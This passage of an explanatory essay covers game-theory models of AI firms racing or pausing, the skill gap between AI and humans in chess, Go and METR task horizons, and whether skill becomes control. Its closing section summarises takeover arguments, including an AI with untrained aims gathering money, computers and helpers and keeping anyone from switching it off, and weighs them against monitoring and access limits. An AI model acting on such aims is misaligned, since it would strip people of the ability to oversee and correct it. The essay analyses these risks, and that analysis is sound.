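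A firm that secretly breaks the restraint gains on its rival at a rate equal to the difference between full speed and the safe pace, until the rival notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the rival takes six months to notice, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, which stops the lead from growing, but it can't catch up because the model doesn't include diffusion of technology between firms.

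Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 49% and cuts its rival's by 18%. Suppose also that the safe pace is half of full speed and that firms discount future profits at 24% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give the longest delay at which mutual restraint can last.

| Yearly disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay that allows restraint |
|---|---|
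| Below 10% | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 11% | 9 months |
| 12% | 18 months |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

When risk is low, even perfect visibility does not help, and when risk is high, neither firm wants to race alone. Visibility matters at intermediate risk, where a firm may gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators such as METR. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in spring 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Such access reassures a rival only if the evaluators are permitted to say how far ahead a company is, and Anthropic's redactions show that companies might not allow this.

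Hidden progress helped close followers stay in the patent races described earlier, but here it helps whichever firm breaks the restraint, including the leader.

### When the leader gives up speed for safety

A leader may also give up its advantage by choice. In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms see each other's progress immediately, a leader can slow to the safe pace while the follower keeps racing until the two are level. This is worthwhile if the follower will then slow down too. If the follower will keep racing regardless, the leader gives up its position for only a short period of safety. In their numerical example, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily and 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it races. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms in a race they would prefer to avoid.

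If the risk is high enough, a leader gains from slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because its own survival is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. Faster safety research also helps, since the leader then has to slow down less to stay safe.

A developer that stops altogether takes a larger risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start level and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The risk of disaster rises as the technology advances and ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop, but usually later than a firm without a serious rival would.

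In a numerical example from the paper, further progress enlarges the market at a rate of 30% a year. When the firms are level, progress also raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year by taking customers from its rival. A firm stops when the yearly disaster rate matches what it would gain by continuing. The disaster rate starts at 20% and grows by about half each year, so two level firms may continue for up to 3.5 years, until it reaches 80%. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 years, when the disaster rate is 43%.

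In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe how the first firm to stop is hurt if its rival is slow to notice. Until the rival notices, its technology keeps improving while the first firm's stands still, which reduces the first firm's profits, and the risk of disaster continues. If the news takes six months on average to reach the rival, and the rival stops as soon as it hears, the firm that stopped first ends up six months behind on average. If the news takes long enough, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain.

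Faster news about whether a rival has stopped shortens the time in which the first firm to stop loses ground, but it also means that each firm gives up less by waiting until it is sure the other has stopped. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger one can let them stop one after the other.

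These results are harsher than they would be for a pause, because stopping is permanent in both models. The models also leave out diffusion, which in Gan's example lets the leader give up most of its speed and stay ahead. A follower with its own automated researchers would depend much less on copying, so the leader could slow down much less without losing its lead.

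## Which model fits AI systems and humans

Besides races between firms or countries, people also speak of a race between AI and humanity. AI has overtaken people in one field after another, and its lead in skill has then grown because it kept improving while people learned from it too slowly to keep up. It is much less certain whether a lead in skill also brings control over money, machines and law.

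### Where the comparison with a research race fails

In a research race, each competitor decides how hard to work and wants the prize for itself. Humans as a group are not a single competitor, because nobody decides how much effort humanity puts into chess or mathematics, and some people gain when AI overtakes others. For example, a software company may profit from a model that programs better than its staff.

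People also build and run the AI systems. A firm that is behind in a patent race can't cut its rival's budget, but companies and governments can decide how much computing power an AI system gets.

People can also use a system that is better than they are. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to a new use. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The better AI let them achieve more without any improvement in their own skills.

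The human part of such a partnership can become less valuable over time. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, described a 2005 online tournament that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seems to add little.

The race comparison fits better when a worker competes with an AI system for the same job, or when a system pursues aims that conflict with people's. Even then, a lead in skill is different from a lead in control. A chess program that can beat any grandmaster owns nothing, and shareholders control engineers who know far more about the product than they do.

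### How long AI took to cross the human range

The research project AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to go from weak to strong human performance. The chess dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), the Go dates from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and the figure for recognising objects in photographs from a summary by AI Impacts (2020).

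| Field | Range crossed | Time taken | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best player | About 49 years (1957 to 2006) | 656 more rating points by 2020 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best player | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | Within five months, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the old one |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years | – |

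The short time for photographs doesn't prove that AI now crosses the human range faster. An untrained adult already recognises most objects, so the range was narrower. The early dates for chess and Go are also rough, because few reliable ratings survive.

In chess, the gap kept growing after computers took the lead. In 2006, the best program had a rating of 2902, 51 points above Kasparov, who was then the highest-rated human. Such a lead predicts a score of about 57% in a match. By 2020, the best program was rated 3558, which was 676 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached, and its predicted score was 98%. These figures are approximate because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.

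The lag in years also grew. The 2006 program was above the human record of 2020, so by 2020 the best humans were at least 14 years behind. By contrast, the lag stays constant when progress compounds for two similar competitors.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

Most work has no rating scale that covers both people and machines. METR instead uses the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person with the relevant expertise.

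Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

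A 27-hour horizon shows how much of a skilled person's work a model can take over. It does not mean that the model is better than people at 27-hour tasks, since it still fails half of them.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculates the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours would really be 12 or 62 hours.

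Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI is weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. METR rated the best test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier all were clearly below it. There were few such tasks, as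 Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so the speed of improvement is hard to estimate.

The difference is larger still in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. The table compares the length of task that models completed 80% of the time with the length predicted by extrapolating from METR's results.

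| Company | Horizon on staff's own tasks | Horizon predicted from METR's results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours |

METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. Staff may also give models vaguer or harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. A lead on test tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a whole job AI can do.

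### Why people cannot keep up without help

Unaided human ability changes slowly. A developer can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers in a day, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Better AI also speeds up research on the next model, but a better chess player doesn't make the next generation learn much faster. People can therefore keep up only if they learn from AI.

In Gan's equation, a follower learns more each month as the gap widens, so the gap eventually settles at a fixed size. A firm can also absorb more by hiring specialists, but each person has limited hours to study. Suppose AI advances by 10 units a year, while people advance by 1 through their own work and can absorb at most 3 from AI. The gap then grows by at least 6 units a year, however wide it gets.

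The gap between AI systems and humans stops growing if AI reaches a ceiling. Computers have been able to play draughts perfectly since 2007, but perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a strong human player can still hope to draw. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling within reach in chess, let alone in science.

AI's lead has discouraged people less than the race models might suggest. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and cited AI's strength as a reason. But more people play chess than ever before, as Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Chess players still compete for prizes that only humans can win. A translator whose customers care only about the text has no such protection, and a company whose AI does the work of beginners has less reason to train them.

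### What Go players learned from AI

The best evidence on how much people learn from a stronger AI comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.86 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. If the program's move gave a 52% chance and the player's gave 49%, the player lost 3 percentage points.

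The quality of professional Go players' moves had hardly changed in 66 years. After AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017, it improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this could add up to 18 percentage points against an opponent who had learned nothing.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not already in their records. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were 0.09 points worse on average, and they came earlier in the game.

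Players seem to have learned something about how to play, as well as which of the program's moves to copy. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation alone could explain the improvement. When they excluded the 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves after the twentieth had also improved, and by that point 99% of games have left every known sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move the program would not have chosen.

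*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the winners of professional games lost 3.43 points per move compared with the program's choices, and the losers lost 3.88. An improvement of 0.6 is larger than the average gap between winner and loser, and about a sixth of the gap between professionals and the program. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different parts of the game.

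Shin and colleagues used the same program to judge moves from every year, so their results show that people improved, but not whether they came closer to the best AI. Go programs were improving too. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89% of its games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May, a gain of about 360 rating points in five months. The gap between human players and the best program may therefore have grown.

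Players have also changed their style, and now leave more connected fights open, as programs do. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The change began in 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then levelled off, which suggests that players adopted much of the new style within a few years. But in close games, players' error rate still rises as these fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate stays low.

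A player that is stronger on average can still have a weakness that others can exploit. Researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, an AI that plays Go. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the method it found and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. People can sometimes beat a stronger AI by learning from a different one.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

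Go players mostly had to work out for themselves why a program preferred a move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that lead to particular plans. They kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

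Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 afterwards. On these puzzles, the grandmasters closed a little over a quarter of the gap to AlphaZero, which is right every time by definition. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets without studying the solutions, so the second set may have been easier.

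The method also favoured ideas that are easy to teach, so people would probably learn less from a random sample of AlphaZero's knowledge. Some lessons still failed. One grandmaster found the right move before studying an idea but not afterwards. Sometimes the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

### When proofs arrive faster than people can study them

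AI now produces important mathematical results faster than specialists can absorb them, whereas people had years to study the chess and Go programs, which did one thing well. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns which calculations require an impractical number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so mathematicians can rely on the result before they understand why it is true.

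STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to such work. Its previous two editions drew about 800 submissions, but its public list for 2027 had 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, each with a video of an author explaining it. A group of academics has also asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them.

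These rules limit how much research gets attention, not how much gets done. If 1,665 papers arrived in a year and specialists could study only 800 in depth, they would have to leave out more than half, however good the papers were. People can use a theorem they don't understand, but they will find it harder to judge which results matter and what to work on next, so they may leave more of those decisions to AI. Outside mathematics, few decisions can be checked with anything like Lean.

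### Whether a lead in skill becomes a lead in control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI system with a large enough lead in skill would take control. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot be sure what aims a system will have. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and no one able to switch the system off. A system far better than people at research, planning and persuasion could acquire money, computers and human helpers, and eventually build its own machinery.

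Yudkowsky often compares this to playing against a strong chess program, which will predictably win even though nobody can predict its moves. But chess gives both sides equal pieces, while people start with nearly all the money, factories and legal authority. With an extra queen and plenty of time, a grandmaster should beat any program. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the real world allows many more moves than chess, including moves nobody has thought of and persuading the people who control those resources.

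*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a strike by a tenth of workers cuts its revenue by 7%. If AI does most of the work and taxes on human labour supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike cuts it by 1%. People might keep the vote but lose much of the bargaining power that makes governments respect it.

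Each step towards this outcome could make sense to whoever takes it. A firm that replaces slow human managers with AI gains customers, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. People could still own the AI companies and live on the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because property rights depend on laws, and people with little economic importance may have little influence over those laws.

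In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both accounts. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades because organisations have to change how they work, and because laws and safety requirements slow adoption most where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories had electricity for about 40 years before they gained much from it, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. A slow spread would give people time to see failures and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They think people could keep control of a more skilled system by limiting its access, monitoring it and requiring approval for important actions, much as companies already limit what employees can do.

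Slow adoption in hospitals or law firms does little to restrain AI inside the companies that develop it. A system there could become much more capable before most of the economy had adopted its predecessors, as the takeoff arguments suppose. Competition may also weaken supervision. A trading firm that waits an hour for a person to approve each decision may have to stop waiting if its rival acts at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that firms also lose money when unreliable systems fail, and that governments can require supervision. Financial losses work best as a restraint when the firm that takes the risk also pays for the failure.

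The evidence since 2025 supports parts of each position. METR's results and the new proofs show that AI has gained skill quickly, which makes it harder to rely on AI staying too weak to be dangerous. Naam's figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's test performance is far ahead of its practical use. STOC changed its rules within a year of AI changing its field, which shows that institutions can respond quickly, but its committee had an unusually simple task and the authority to act alone.

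None of this shows what would happen with a system far more capable than today's, because people still do most of the work and can still withdraw money, chips and access. The dispute depends largely on whether people could recover from a mistake. If they could, control resembles a race with no finish line, in which people can lose ground and regain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not recover from the first serious failure. If they are right, being able to catch up later would not help, just as a firm gains nothing by improving its design after a rival has won the patent.
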